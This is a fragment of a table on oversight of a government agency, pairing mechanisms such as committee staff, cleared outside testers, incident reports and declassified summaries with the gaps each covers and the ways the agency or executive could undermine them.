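| Technical staff for committees | Legislators accept a false or incomplete account | The agency withholds the data |
| Cleared outside testers | Nobody inside the agency understands how the system behaves | The agency supplies a different version or removes the testers |
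| Incident reports | Staff know about a mistake but overseers do not | Nobody notices the mistake or admits it |
| Declassified summaries | Overseers know about a problem but cannot tell the public | The executive branch delays the summary or leaves out the problem |
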